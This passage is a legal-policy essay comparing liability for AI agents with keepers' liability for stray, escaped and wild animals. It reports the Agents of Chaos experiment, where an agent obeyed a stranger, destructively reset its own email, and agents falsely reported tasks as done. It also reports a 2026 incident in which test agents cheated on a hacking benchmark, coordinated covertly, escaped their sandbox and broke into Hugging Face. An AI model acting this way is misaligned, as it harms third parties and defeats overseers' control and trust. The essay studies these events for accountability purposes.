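Newport's example helps people who defend the comparison with animals, since he uses an animal to direct attention to a person. Courts have long done the same. In *May v Burdett*, a man was liable to Mrs May because the monkey he kept had a habit of biting, so attributing a dangerous will to the animal strengthened the case against him.

"Rogue" is a better excuse in employment law than in animal law. A company whose employee went rogue may escape liability by arguing that he was on a frolic, acting for his own purposes and not the company's. Lior has to remove this excuse before her rule can hold companies responsible for agents that drift. The law on dangerous animals developed for creatures whose acts nobody ordered, and it never contained the excuse. The Henleys didn't tell their horses to bolt onto the road, and the House of Lords didn't need to ask whose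 purposes the horses were serving.

Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2018), in *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, argue that comparisons with animals mislead people about both the moral status of humanoid robots and legal liability. According to the University of Bergen's summary, their reason is that animals are living things that suffer, while robots are machines that don't. This difference matters a great deal for whether a robot could have a right to stay like a pigeon's, but much less for liability, because the monkey's bite would have hurt Mrs May just as much if the monkey had felt nothing.

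"Wild" and "feral" are more misleading than "rogue". Most people know that a tiger in a city must have had a keeper, but they don't expect anybody to be responsible for a fox. A company whose agent had escaped would benefit if the public thought of the agent as a fox, so journalists who call an agent "wild" or "feral" should also name the company.

Lior's objection about purpose holds for an agent that does what its operator wants. If the cold store company told its agent to cut the bill by any means, it would be odd to ask what the company knew about the agent's habits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that American agency law makes a principal liable for harmful conduct that it authorised or later ratified, and for how it chose, trained and oversaw the agent. If the company learned in the morning that its bill had fallen because the freezers were off, and left them off, it would arguably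 have ratified what the agent did. The rules for animal keepers have no good equivalent of ratification.

Animal law also doesn't help with much of the ordinary work that agents do. A dog can't promise a customer a discount, as Air Canada's chatbot did, or sign a contract. Agency law has rules for when an agent's promises bind the principal. Lior's other example is a hiring program that selects only one segment of the population, which harms people without physically injuring them or damaging property.

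The comparison with employees becomes less useful when nobody is giving the agent work. The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who's to blame?* argues that the law can deal with many of agents' mistakes, but that harder questions arise when delegation turns into loss of control. Lior accepts that her analogy may no longer apply in general once AI systems outgrow the purpose of serving people, but says that a principal's death merely changes who the potential principals are. That works if a man dies and an heir takes over his trading program. If he has no heirs, nobody is directing the program or has any duty to supervise it, and it is more like a stray dog that somebody has to catch.

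## Whether control comes in grades, as it does with free-roaming dogs

Nobody controls the dead man's trading program. Other agents will have somebody who pays for them but never looks at them, or five people who each direct them a little, and it isn't obvious whether to call such agents controlled. Vets and city officials have the same difficulty with dogs. According to *Stepping up dog population management to achieve rabies elimination*, from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), the world has more than 700 million dogs, and 75 per cent of them roam freely. Many of these dogs belong to somebody. Taylor, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Dog Population Management in Rabies Elimination*, report that in most places researchers have studied, most dogs have an identifiable owner, who may be one person or a group of neighbours.

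### Dependence and restriction

In 1988 the World Health Organization (WHO) classified dogs by how much they depend on people and how much people restrict them. The categories in the table come from a scholarly summary that Friedrich reproduces in *Benutzer:Anka Friedrich/FamilDg*, a German Wikipedia user page.

| Category | Depends on people | Restricted by people | For example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
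| Restricted dog | Fully | Fully | A dog that leaves the yard only on a lead |
| Family dog | Fully | Partly | A pet that wanders all day and comes home to eat |
| Neighbourhood dog | Partly | Partly or not at all | A dog that several households feed |
| Feral dog | Not at all | Not at all | A dog that avoids people and finds its own food |

WHO and the World Society for the Protection of Animals published *Guidelines for dog population management* two years later, in 1990, and researchers still sort dogs in much the same way.

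In WHO's list, dogs that depend less on people are also less restricted, but the two don't have to go together. A pet that has just slipped out of the gate is unrestricted but still depends on people completely. A feral dog that a warden has just caged is fully restricted but doesn't yet depend on people for food. Dependence and restriction also give people different kinds of influence. Restricting a dog takes a fence or a lead, but a neighbour who has neither can still influence where a hungry dog goes by moving its food bowl.

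The International Companion Animal Management Coalition (ICAM), a group of animal welfare and veterinary organisations, divides roaming dogs a little differently. ICAM's *Humane Dog Population Management Guidance* (2019) lists owned dogs that roam, owned dogs that are lost, community dogs and unowned dogs. A community dog gets regular care from several people, who name it and know something of its history. ICAM puts all four on a continuum and warns that nobody can reliably tell them apart on the street. One dog can also move along it. ICAM imagines a puppy whose owner abandons it, which then charms the neighbours into looking after it until one of them adopts it. (Truly feral dog populations are rare, in ICAM's view, and usually can't sustain themselves.)

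The word "stray" fits badly into such a scheme. WHO recommended keeping it for dogs "not in compliance with local regulations", so whether a dog is a stray depends on whether somebody has broken a rule. WOAH's standards, the *Terrestrial Animal Health Code*, have replaced "stray dog" with "free-roaming dog". A report by WOAH's expert group, OIE (2021), which uses the organisation's old initials, explained that the new term describes what a dog is doing now and implies nothing about who owns it. When a comment on the draft objected that the change would dilute the focus on strays, the group replied that owned dogs often contribute to the problem.

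### Working out which dogs have an owner

A survey in Bangladesh shows how hard it is to place dogs on these scales. *Chasing rabies herd immunity* (Swedberg, Siddiqi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 vaccination campaign in two cities and two less crowded districts. Afterwards, interviewers visited 2,442 households, with 13,536 people in total, and asked how many dogs each household owned and whether each dog roamed always, sometimes or never. The households reported 182 dogs.

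Meanwhile, other teams walked the streets of each area on two consecutive days and noted what every dog looked like. They saw 2,056 dogs on the first day and 1,946 on the second, and they had seen 930 of the second day's dogs (48 per cent) the day before. The first day's walk had therefore probably found about 48 per cent of all the roaming dogs, which implies a total of roughly 4,300 along the routes. The researchers used a slightly refined version of this calculation and scaled the result up to each community.

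The researchers then subtracted the roaming dogs that households had claimed from the total number of roaming dogs and counted the rest as unowned, without identifying any particular dog as unowned. By this method, 63.5 per cent of all dogs were owned and roaming, 29.7 per cent were unowned, and about 7 per cent stayed at home. The researchers call all the dogs in the second group "unowned community dogs", but their method can't distinguish a dog that a whole street feeds from one that nobody cares for.

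The result also depends on which dogs people say they own. *Companion and free-ranging Bali dogs*, a study of dogs' personalities, describes caretakers who provide food, medical help and occasional shelter but don't regard themselves as owners. *Coexistence of Diversified Dog Socialities and Territorialities in the City of Concepción* describes dogs that associate food with particular households whose members insist the dogs aren't theirs, so a survey that asks how many dogs people own would miss them.

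A slower method gives more detail. *Dog Ecology and Rabies Knowledge of Owners and Non-Owners in Sanur* reports that about ten people spent a year in Sanur, in Bali, trying to record every dog and meet every owner and carer. They counted 5,809 owned dogs and 200 unowned ones. The gap between 3 per cent unowned in Sanur and 30 per cent in Bangladesh may be a real difference between the two places. Either way, the Sanur team knew whom to ask about each dog's vaccinations, and subtraction doesn't provide that information.

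A cloud company could apply the Bangladeshi calculation to agents by counting those running on its machines and subtracting the number its customers report. This would give the number of unclaimed agents, but the company would still have to find out which ones they were and whether somebody was quietly paying for them.

### Whether feeding a dog makes someone answerable

These distinctions have come before India's Supreme Court. Under the Animal Birth Control Rules 2023, cities sterilise and vaccinate street dogs and normally return them to where they caught them. Indian courts and newspapers call all these dogs strays, even those that have lived in the same lane since birth.

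Business Standard's *SC refuses to change verdict on stray dog removal from public institutions* describes how India's Supreme Court took up the issue of stray dogs on its own initiative in July 2025 because of reports of bites and rabies, particularly among children. On 11 August two judges ordered the authorities in and around Delhi to move stray dogs into shelters and not release them. Dog feeders and welfare groups protested. On 22 August a bench of three judges ruled that confining every dog without checking whether there was room would be "unworkable". They ordered cities to return sterilised and vaccinated dogs to their streets, except for rabid and aggressive ones, and to set up feeding zones.

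On 7 November the court told every state to remove dogs from schools, hospitals, sports complexes, and bus and railway stations, and keep them in shelters. On 19 May 2026 it refused to change this order. The court has in effect graded places as well as dogs, since a sterilised dog may live in a lane but not in a hospital yard.

The judges were dealing with a serious problem. The Indian Express' *4.8 lakh dog bites, 42 deaths* (2026) cites figures from the judgment showing that Tamil Nadu alone recorded about 263,000 bites and 17 rabies deaths in four months. Sterilising dogs and returning them would not reduce bites, as WOAH accepts, because the dogs are still on the street.

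The court also asked who should pay. At a hearing in January, Justice Vikram Nath said it would probably make states pay heavy compensation for bites, and he told people who feed dogs to take them home and keep them, according to Republic World's *'For Every Dog Bite, Dog-Feeders Will Be Held Accountable'* (2026). These were remarks in court, not an order. The Indian Express' *Will dog lovers take responsibility for bites?* reports that the judges asked in the May judgment whether people and organisations that want dogs to stay in public places would accept liability for the injuries the dogs cause. They noted that no clear framework exists for deciding this, so the judgment didn't make feeders liable in general.

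The court did attach a condition for one university, NALSAR, a law school in Hyderabad. Its animal law centre wanted to go on sterilising, vaccinating and releasing dogs on campus. The court allowed this as an experiment, provided the centre undertook to accept liability for any stray dog bite there. This is closer to the English rule for tigers than to the one for dogs. It also covers bites by a dog that wandered in that morning and that the centre had never seen. But the centre can refuse the liability and give up its dogs.

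An ordinary feeder's liability for a bite should depend on what she could have done to prevent it. Suppose a retired teacher feeds six dogs beside a playground at seven every evening, and one of them bites a boy who steps too near the bowl. She chose the place and the hour, and ICAM tells carers to avoid places and times that are likely to cause conflict, so it seems fair to make her pay. If the same dog bites a cyclist at noon half a mile away, she could not have held it back. She could have stopped feeding it, but it would still have been on the street, and hungrier. Charging her for the noon bite would treat her as the owner because the dog partly depends on her, although she has almost no power to restrict it.

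Broad liability could also discourage people from caring for dogs. ICAM expects carers to get community dogs sterilised and vaccinated, and to fetch a vet when a dog is ill. If looking after a dog made the teacher liable for everything it did, she would have a reason to avoid leaving a record at the vet's. The court's reasoning is stronger against an organisation that goes to court to keep dogs where a city wants to remove them, because it does more than feed the dogs. Without its efforts, somebody else might have taken them away.

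Someone who catches, sterilises and marks a dog before releasing it has a closer connection to it than someone who only feeds it. An older edition of the OIE's *Terrestrial Animal Health Code* said that such a mark identifies "a level of 'ownership'" by the body responsible. The current edition still recommends marking but omits the phrase. The older wording was vague, but it reflected the fact that a city that releases a dog has held it and decided what to do with it.

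In July 2026 the same court made the state's role more explicit for cattle. According to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court asks states to stop cattle straying on roads* (2026), the case began in 2007, when a stray bull in Punjab attacked a man who later died. The court asked the central and state governments to set up a way to compensate victims. It also told them to make tagging compulsory for all animals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Develop Mechanism for Compensation in Accidents due to Stray Animals* (2026).

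### Three agents on the same scales

For an agent, restriction covers anything people can do to limit it, such as taking away a tool, changing its instructions or switching it off. Dependence is its need for people to supply the money, machine and model that keep it running.

An antiques dealer sets up an agent to bid in online auctions, pays a cloud company for a year in advance, and stops reading the agent's reports in March. The agent depends completely on her account. She hardly restricts it, but she could log in tonight and stop it, so it is like a family dog that is out all day. If she dies in April, the agent still depends completely on the account, but she can no longer restrict it. WHO's scheme has no category for a fully dependent dog that nobody restricts, perhaps because such a dog soon has to find another source of food. The agent could run like this until the following spring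 because the account is prepaid.

WOAH's rule for dog owners would suit the dealer's case while she is alive. An owner is responsible for a dog, and for any puppies it has, until the dog dies or somebody else takes it on. The dealer would therefore still be responsible after losing interest in March, including for any agents that hers had started.

An agent that several people instruct is close to a neighbourhood dog. Suppose a tenants' association has an agent that reports repairs to the landlord. Any of the five committee members can message it, and the treasurer pays the bill. As with the dog, each member may assume that another is keeping an eye on it. The agent is worse in one respect, because a dog called by five people can go to only one of them, while the agent can carry out all five people's instructions, and perhaps those of someone outside the committee.

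An agent might translate court rulings and publish them for free, funded by 300 people who each send $5 a month to its wallet. If it costs $600 a month to run, after ten months it will have saved $9,000, enough for another 15 months if every donor stopped at once. The donors are like people who leave out scraps for stray dogs. Together they keep the agent going, but none of them can direct or stop it, and it would be harsh to make one of them pay for a libel in a translation. If the money sits in a shared treasury where any three of five key holders can block payments, those five have real power to restrict the agent. If they let payments continue after learning of the libel, they look much more like people who keep a dog they know bites.

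### Agents that obeyed the wrong person

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six agents on a pair of chat servers for *Agents of Chaos*. Each agent had an owner, the operator who had configured it and could change or revoke its permissions. Each also had its own virtual machine, email account and memory, and could run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them.

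One agent, Ash, belonged to a man called Chris. Natalie, who had no authority over Ash, asked it to keep a made-up password secret. Ash agreed, but later let slip that a secret existed, and Natalie asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and Ash eventually proposed resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved this, and approved it again when Ash asked a second time. Ash then reset the account, which cut it off from its own mail.

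Ash was well controlled on both dog scales, because its owner controlled the machine it ran on and could have withdrawn its permissions at any time. But neither scale measures whom an agent obeys. This matters less for dogs, because a lead holds a dog even if it prefers strangers to its owner. Much of an operator's everyday control over an agent consists of written instructions, which any stranger who can write to the agent can also give. Other agents in the experiment also complied with people who didn't own them, disclosed sensitive information or accepted a false identity.

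The experiment doesn't show how often this happens. Shapira and colleagues wanted to find out what could go wrong, for which one example is enough, and they say they didn't try to estimate failure rates. They also let untrusted people message the agents directly, against the guidance for OpenClaw, the open-source software that ran the agents. A more careful operator would have kept Natalie out. The association's agent can't avoid the problem so easily, because several people are supposed to write to it, and it has to distinguish between them.

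The same experiment shows that an unattended agent is not necessarily independent. The agents ran day and night, and every half hour the software prompted them to look for something to do, but they rarely used the opportunity. They usually asked for detailed instructions, and Ash did so even after being told to act on its own. When an owner told an agent to check its email and reply when appropriate, it answered the same messages repeatedly until people had spent several days refining the instruction.

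### When a yes or no is better

Grades of control are most useful for choosing a remedy. In the Bangladeshi campaign, temporary clinics in places such as markets and schools covered about 16 per cent of the dogs, while teams that went out to catch dogs, guided by live data, covered about 45 per cent. Clinics work best where dogs have owners who will bring them. Similarly, a message to the antiques dealer might be enough to deal with her agent. Writing to 300 donors would take much longer to work, so it would be better to contact the key holders, if there are any, or the company that owns the machine.

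Grades are less useful in an emergency. Suppose the tenants' agent starts sending threats to the landlord one night. The treasurer can cancel the next payment, but the machine is paid for until December. The secretary can send new instructions, but the agent ignores them. The only person with the password to the machine left the committee last year. Everybody has some control, so on a graded scale the agent would look like a well-kept neighbourhood dog, even though nobody on the committee can stop it that night. The committee would have found this gap if it had asked beforehand whether anyone could stop the agent.

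Dog researchers sometimes reduce grades to a single distinction for similar reasons. *Sociodemographic and Dog‐Management Factors Associated With Free‐Roaming Dogs*, a study in Nigeria and Sierra Leone, recorded dogs as fully confined, partly confined or free-roaming, but grouped the last two for analysis because both move about unrestricted at least some of the time. This makes sense if the concern is rabies, since an hour outside is long enough for a rabid animal to bite a dog. It makes less sense for deciding what to do next, because the owner of a partly confined dog can keep it in.

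The yes-or-no question needs careful wording. A cloud company can always switch off one of its machines, so in a sense the answer for the tenants' agent was always yes. But the company couldn't act until somebody told it which machine to stop and persuaded it that the request was genuine. It would be better to ask whether a named person can stop the agent within, say, ten minutes, and to make that person try it. That person should check the machine itself, because Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported a task complete when the system's state showed otherwise.

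Even a reliable yes means only that somebody could stop the trouble after noticing it. Chris could have switched Ash off at any point in its conversation with Natalie, but the mail account was still lost. A test for agents that take messages from outsiders should therefore also check what happens when someone without authority asks for something destructive.

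## Who answers after an animal escapes or is abandoned

By the time an AI agent does harm, the person who could have stopped it may have lost the password, gone bankrupt or walked away. Lawmakers have faced the same problem with animals and have handled it in opposite ways. In ancient Rome, a man whose bear escaped was no longer responsible for it. In England today, the last keeper of an escaped animal stays responsible until someone else becomes its keeper.

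### The Roman bear

The Roman rule comes from the *Institutes*, a law textbook that the emperor Justinian issued in 533 with the force of law. According to Project Gutenberg's English translation, the victim of a kicking horse or a goring bull could sue its owner, who could either pay for the damage or hand over the animal. But someone hurt by a runaway bear could not sue its former owner, because his ownership ended when the bear escaped. The *Digest*, a longer collection of Roman legal writing, has the same rule. In the translation that Université Grenoble Alpes hosts, a jurist adds that he can keep the carcass if he kills the escaped bear.

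The victim had a second difficulty, since this kind of claim covered only animals that had acted against their nature, and bears are naturally savage. Roman magistrates called aediles partly closed this gap by forbidding people to keep dogs, boars, bears or lions near a public road. If such an animal injured a free man, its owner had to pay whatever the judge thought fair, and double the amount of any other damage. The lawyer Patrick Bracher notes that the person in charge of the animal was liable even if he didn't own it. The *Institutes* don't explain whether he still had to pay if the bear had escaped before it hurt anyone.

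The owner of a bear lost it so easily because, in Roman law, a wild animal belonged to its captor only while he controlled it. It regained its "natural liberty" once he lost sight of it or could no longer easily pursue it, and then it belonged to whoever caught it next. A bear that had just climbed out of its pit still belonged to its owner if he was close behind.

Some wild animals, such as pigeons and tamed deer, leave and come back. Under Roman law, such an animal still belonged to its owner as long as it intended to return. Lawyers call this intention *animus revertendi*. An animal's intention can't be observed directly, so the test in practice was whether it usually came back.

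The rule was different for geese and hens because they aren't wild. If they took fright and flew off, they still belonged to their owner wherever they went, and anyone who kept them for profit was a thief. A runaway AI agent is more like a goose than a bear, since people made it and it never had a natural liberty to regain. A company would therefore have trouble using Justinian's rule for wild animals to disown its agent.

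### A sea lion and a fox

American courts adopted these rules, mostly from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone. In *Mullett v. Bradley*, which the Supreme Court of New York decided in 1898, Mullett had obtained a sea lion from islands off California and sent it east by rail to fill an order. The buyers rejected it because it had wounds from its capture. He left it on an island in Long Island Sound, and within days it was gone. About two weeks later a fisherman caught it off New Jersey, some seventy miles away, and sold it to Bradley. Mullett found out a year later and demanded the animal back.

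He argued that the sea lion hadn't regained its natural liberty, because its kind lives only on the Pacific coast. The court held that an animal has its natural liberty wherever it is free from artificial restraint and able to provide for itself. The sea lion also had no habit of returning, so Bradley kept it. Time reports that another sea lion, Cyril, escaped from a Canadian zoo in 1958 and turned up near a boathouse in Ohio. The Americans sent him home, although the 1898 ruling suggested that they could have kept him.

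The Supreme Court of Colorado reached the opposite result in *E. A. Stephens & Co. v. Albers* (1927), a case about a silver fox called McKenzie Duncan. Albers had bought him for $750 to start a fur farm. Within two weeks the fox escaped through an unfastened gate and over the outer fence, and the chase ended at nightfall. The next evening a rancher six miles away shot him near a chicken house. A trapper sold the pelt for $75 to a dealer who had handled more than 30,000 skins but didn't check this one for marks of ownership, although the fox had a number tattooed in his ears.

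Duncan had fled at almost the first opportunity, so Albers would have lost under the test of returning. Chief Justice Burke refused to apply it because he thought the old rule unsuited to an industry that by 1922 had about 500 ranches and 15,000 captive foxes in the United States. He was "loath to believe" that somebody could catch an elephant in an Iowa cornfield and defy its former owner. He also relied on the fact that the dealer knew or should have known that the seller wasn't the owner, that the pelt was tattooed, and that foxes of this kind didn't live wild in that area.

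Other courts have tried to get around the rule. In *Kesler v. Jones*, a fox still belonged to her owners because they were chasing her when somebody killed her near her pen. Burke cites two cases, about a canary and a buffalo calf, in which judges inferred a habit of returning from a single return. In *Conti v. ASPCA* (Animal Legal & Historical Center), a dispute over an escaped parrot, the court explained that people can normally reclaim lost property from whoever finds it, but that with an animal the court must first ask whether it is domesticated or wild.

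Burke seems right that it matters where the animal turns up. A sea lion in the Atlantic is a sign that somebody has lost one, but a hunter in fox country can't be expected to guess that a particular fox came from a farm. Like the sea lion, an AI agent on a stranger's server is always a sign that somebody has lost one.

Neither court had to decide who would pay if the animal had bitten somebody, but Burke wrote that liability for an escaped animal "has no relation" to whether the former owner still owns it. If a man carries a rattlesnake into his neighbour's house and it bites a child, he has to pay because he put it there, but he can't claim compensation from another neighbour who kills the snake the next day. Roman law had linked liability to ownership. Separating them makes it possible to let the fisherman keep the sea lion while Mullett pays for anyone it bit before it was caught.

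### Keepers who stay keepers

Under the *Animals Act 1971*, too, responsibility for an animal can outlast ownership. An animal's keeper is anyone who owns or possesses it, or who heads a household in which a child under sixteen does. When an animal stops being anyone's property or leaves someone's possession, its last keeper remains its keeper under section 6(3) until someone else becomes one. The last keeper of a bear like Justinian's would therefore still be liable for harm it did a month after escaping. A man who abandoned his dog in a wood would also remain its keeper, but he would usually be liable only if he knew the dog was dangerous.

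France has had a similar rule since 1804. Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) reproduces the original wording of the article, now numbered 1243, which makes the owner of an animal, or whoever is using it, responsible for the damage it causes, whether it was in their keeping or had strayed or escaped. According to UNJF, which publishes French law-teaching material, that person is presumed liable unless the damage resulted from *force majeure* (roughly, an event that nobody could have foreseen or resisted) or from an act of the victim or a third party that amounts to *force majeure*. The rule applies to people who hold an animal as well as those who own it, according to a government reply to a parliamentary question published by the Assemblée nationale. Another reply on the same site explains that the keeper of a potentially dangerous animal can also commit an offence by letting it wander.

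The American Restatements treat escaped animals less uniformly. Section 507 of the first Restatement of Torts, reproduced in vLex's *King v. Blue Mountain Forest Ass'n*, makes the possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for harm from its dangerous tendencies. Section 508 provides an exception for indigenous animals after they escape. A man whose wolf escapes in Montana and returns to the wild may therefore avoid strict liability for what it does later, but he wouldn't if it were a tiger. This is presumably because people in Montana already live with wolves, and after a while nobody can tell this one from the others.

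In a commentary on escaped laboratory monkeys, excerpted by the University of Toronto Faculty of Law (2024), the law professors Angela Fernandez and Justin Marceau write that a captor generally stays liable after an escape but may lose ownership, especially if the animal joins an existing wild population. It isn't always obvious what counts as native. Rhesus macaques come from Asia, but a colony has lived freely on an island in South Carolina for more than forty years, so a keeper whose monkey escaped nearby could argue that the species now belongs there.

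Section 22 of the newer Restatement (Third), which appears in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, applies to the "owner or possessor" of a wild animal. Someone who has lost both ownership and possession could argue that the section doesn't cover them. Under the English Act, section 6(3) prevents that argument.

Someone who remains liable for an animal after it escapes may not be liable for every accident it causes. *Byram v. Main* quotes an example from the Restatement (Second) in which a tame bear escapes and goes to sleep on a road, and a careful driver hits it on a dark night. The possessor isn't strictly liable, because the crash had nothing to do with why people fear bears. An English court might well decide otherwise, since under the Act a keeper is liable even for damage an elephant causes by stumbling.

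### What each rule rewards

Suppose the owner of a struggling circus has a bear that costs £200 a week to feed and has begun to attack people. If his liability ended with his ownership, the cheapest solution would be to leave the cage open. Once the bear was out of sight, he would no longer own it or be liable as its owner for what it did. If he chased it with a net and kept it in view, he would still own it and be liable. He might have to pay for deliberately letting it out, but the victim would have to prove how the cage came to be open.

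Justinian's rule gives strangers a reason to catch an escaped animal, because they can keep it. That works for a sea lion that a fisherman can sell. But few people would want a bear that attacks people, and even fewer would want an agent that steals passwords, so the rule gives people less reason to catch dangerous animals and agents, which the public most needs recaptured.

Under the English rule, a circus owner who opens the cage saves only the cost of the feed. He has good reason to chase the bear and call the police, because he will have to pay for any harm that a warning could have prevented. This holds only if people can trace the bear to him. If nobody can, as happened with Florida's first pythons, he does better by keeping quiet, because calling the police would identify him as the owner.

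He could also give the bear to somebody who has no money. Section 6(3) releases the old keeper as soon as there is a new one, whether or not the new one could pay damages. A company with a troublesome agent could similarly transfer it to a shell company with almost no money. Legislators adapting the rule to agents could prevent this by keeping the old operator liable until the new one had insurance.

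### People who take in a stray

A woman who catches a loose dog to keep it off a motorway has it in her possession, which would make her its keeper under the basic definition. But under section 6(4), someone who takes in an animal to stop it causing damage, or to return it to its owner, doesn't become its keeper merely by possessing it. The previous keeper stays liable in the meantime. The woman would lose this protection if she decided to keep the dog for herself, because it depends on her purpose.

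The Act also lets a farmer detain somebody else's livestock when he finds them on his land, and the owner has to pay for the damage they did there, the reasonable cost of feeding them and the cost of finding out whose they are. The farmer loses the right to hold them after 48 hours unless he has told the police, and also the owner if he knows who that is. After 14 days he can sell them at a market or auction, and the owner can recover whatever is left after the farmer's claim and the costs of the sale.

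The timetable for horses in England is shorter. The person holding the horse has to notify the police within 24 hours. If the owner hasn't claimed it and paid for the damage and expenses within 96 hours, not counting weekends and public holidays, the horse belongs to the person holding it, who can sell it or have it destroyed.

A rule like this would suit a cloud company that finds an agent behaving suspiciously on one of its machines. The company could freeze the agent, notify the account holder and the authorities, keep a copy for a fixed period and then delete it. The operator would pay for the storage and the investigation. Freezing the agent wouldn't make the company answerable for what the agent had already done, just as catching the dog doesn't make the woman answerable for an earlier bite. A security researcher who captured a copy to study it could have the same protection, as long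 as he kept it isolated and didn't put it to work for himself.

### Collars, tattoos and chips

All of this depends on finding the keeper. Blackstone, whom Burke quotes, thought that nobody could lawfully take a deer that came and went with a collar on. McKenzie Duncan's tattoos were still legible on the dried pelt and helped Albers show whose it was. The modern equivalent is a microchip, which England has required in dogs since 2016 and in pet cats since 2024. The chip carries only a number, which a vet or warden scans and looks up in a database of keepers, so it is of little use if the keeper has moved without updating the record.

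A chip doesn't determine who is liable, but it makes it possible to trace the last keeper, who then has much less to gain by keeping quiet after an escape. Under section 9 of the Act, a farmer who shoots a dog that has been attacking his sheep has a defence if the dog is still nearby, nobody has it under control, there is no practicable way to find out whose it is, and he tells the police within 48 hours. Owners therefore also protect their dogs by putting a name and telephone number on the collar.

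The same incentive could work for agents. If a host had to notify the operator of a labelled agent before deleting it, but could delete an unlabelled one immediately, operators who stood to lose something would label their agents. The companies that supply the agent also keep records, which are harder to tamper with than a label in the agent's own files. The cloud company knows which account rented the machine, and a developer that supplies its model over the network knows which account sent each request. But an account may not identify the operator, since someone can open one with a stolen card, which is like registering a dog in a stranger's name.

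### Four agents under both rules

If a legislature applied Justinian's rule to AI agents, on the reading most generous to operators, an operator would stop being answerable once her agent was out of her control and hard to recover. Under the English rule, she would remain answerable until somebody else took it on. Whether she then had to pay even if she had not been careless would depend on whether the law treated the agent more like a tiger or a dog.

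The antiques dealer who stopped reading her auction agent's reports is responsible for it under both rules, because she can still log in and stop it. Neglecting a thing wasn't abandonment in Roman law, because the owner had to throw it away intending to no longer own it. The rules differ if she loses her password and the cloud company won't issue a new one. Under Justinian's rule she would no longer be responsible, so forgetting a password would become an easy way to get rid of an agent. Under the English rule she would still be responsible, so she would have a reason to keep pressing the cloud company or cancel the payments.

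After a travel company goes into liquidation, its agent might keep charging customers' cards for flights that no longer exist. While the company exists, it still owns the agent and can recover it, so it is liable under both rules, but the customers would have to claim alongside its other creditors. A rule like section 6(4) would protect a liquidator who took over the agent only to shut it down, but a liquidator who left it running to collect money for the creditors could arguably become a keeper himself.

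Once the company is dissolved, its customers can no longer hold it liable under the English rule. The property of a dissolved English company normally passes to the Crown, and the Animals Act binds the Crown, but the Crown can disclaim property it doesn't want. If the developer had been running the model on its own machines, the customers could still sue it as a second keeper. Otherwise, they would need money set aside earlier, such as the bonds that Stone and Stone propose for robots.

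A man who downloads published weights and uses them to run an agent that sells fake investments is the agent's operator, and he is liable for it under both rules. The developer, like a dog breeder after the sale, probably isn't. But the man is hard to find. He has no account with the developer to trace or close, and if he paid for the server with a stolen card, the host's records lead to the cardholder, who is another victim. The English rule then holds the man liable even though nobody can identify him.

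Burke's rattlesnake example suggests another way to hold the developer liable. The man with the snake is liable because he put a dangerous thing where it could hurt people, whether or not he owned it. That reasoning could apply to a developer that published a model after its own tests had shown it stealing passwords. It fits poorly if the model was harmless until someone else trained it to defraud people.

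The operator of an escaped agent built on such a model might invoke the exception for native animals by arguing that thousands of strangers run the same model, so his copy has joined the wild population. A court should reject this argument, because the other copies have their own operators and nobody would have had to put up with his copy if he hadn't started it.

If a stranger steals the password to a dentist's booking agent and uses it to send patients false bills, Justinian's rule in its generous form would release the dentist once he had lost control. The English rule would not, because the dentist still owns the agent, the thief possesses it, and the Act counts both as keepers. The patients could sue either of them, but would probably be able to find only the dentist.

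That is harsh on a dentist who took every sensible precaution. The French article is more flexible, since it refers to the owner *or* the person using the animal, and a theft that the owner could neither foresee nor prevent may excuse him. A dentist who used his surgery's name as the password would have a weak claim to that excuse. In England, a dentist could also rely on *Jaundrill v Gillett*, where an intruder let the horses out, and argue that the thief's instructions, rather than anything peculiar to the agent, caused the loss. That would be harder to argue if he knew, as Ash did, that the agent obeyed anyone who wrote to it.

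Neither rule helps the people the untraceable man defrauded, or the dissolved company's customers if the developer wasn't a keeper. The dead man's trading program causes the same difficulty if he left no heirs and no money outside its wallet. A fund could compensate the victims, just as India's Supreme Court wants people hurt by stray cattle to be compensated. A legislature would have to decide whether taxpayers or the companies that sell agents should pay into it.

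## Which category the agents of 2026 fall into

Many reports about the break-ins that AI companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 said the agents had escaped. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, thinks people misunderstand each other when they use such terms loosely, so he separates four kinds of behaviour. An agent breaks in when it gets into someone else's system without permission, as human hackers do. It breaks out when it gets past the barriers its operator put up to contain it. Sourbut wrote in October that both had happened. He considers the other two, full escape and insider infiltration, hypothetical but perhaps not far off.

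Full escape matters most for deciding which animal category an agent belongs to. Fortune (2026) describes a hypothetical case worse than July's, in which a model copies itself onto another machine and multiplies beyond the system it was running on. A dog that digs under the fence and gets into the neighbour's henhouse has broken out and then broken in, but it is still its owner's dog, and it isn't a stray if the owner can call it home. When a company is testing agents on its own machines, only something like a full escape could produce a stray, let alone a feral population.

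### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack by starting tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox. It had switched off some of the safeguards its products have, to measure the most the models could do.

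Some of the exercises were impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises that agents discussed with one another during the incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents left each other messages through a shared internal service, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the marking program worked. Agents had already got correct answers by cheating, but they warned each other that the program would also check how they had found them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

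The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using these notes, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the hacking tests, and the staff on call advise that there is no need to stop them |
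| 5–7 July | After the agents' activity causes an outage, OpenAI takes the shared service offline, closes the gaps it knows about and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents get onto the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
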